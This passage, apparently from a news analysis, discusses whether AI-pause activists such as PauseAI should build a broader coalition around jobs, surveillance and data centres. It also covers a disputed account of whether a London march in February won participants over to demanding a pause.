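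Others want a much broader coalition than PauseAI does. Transformer quotes Alex McCoy of Humans First, a political advocacy group, who argues that Congress will legislate on AI anyway and that the constituencies that turn up will shape the legislation. He expects the protests that matter to be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. John Sherman, who runs a group that warns the public about extinction, calls these issues "side roads" to the same destination. Leicht's fear that extinction would drop off the agenda is a weaker objection to this approach, because extinction already ranks last among the public's concerns about AI in Seismic's polling.

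That reply works only if people who join over jobs or data centres go on to support limits on advanced AI. The London march in February was a small test of this, since it brought PauseAI together with artists, environmentalists and critics of big technology companies. PauseAI's organisers say that people who came because of present-day harms ended the day agreeing on a pause. Someone who attended disputes this, saying that each table at the assembly listed its own worries, nobody appeared to change their mind, and the organisers had decided before the march to demand a pause.
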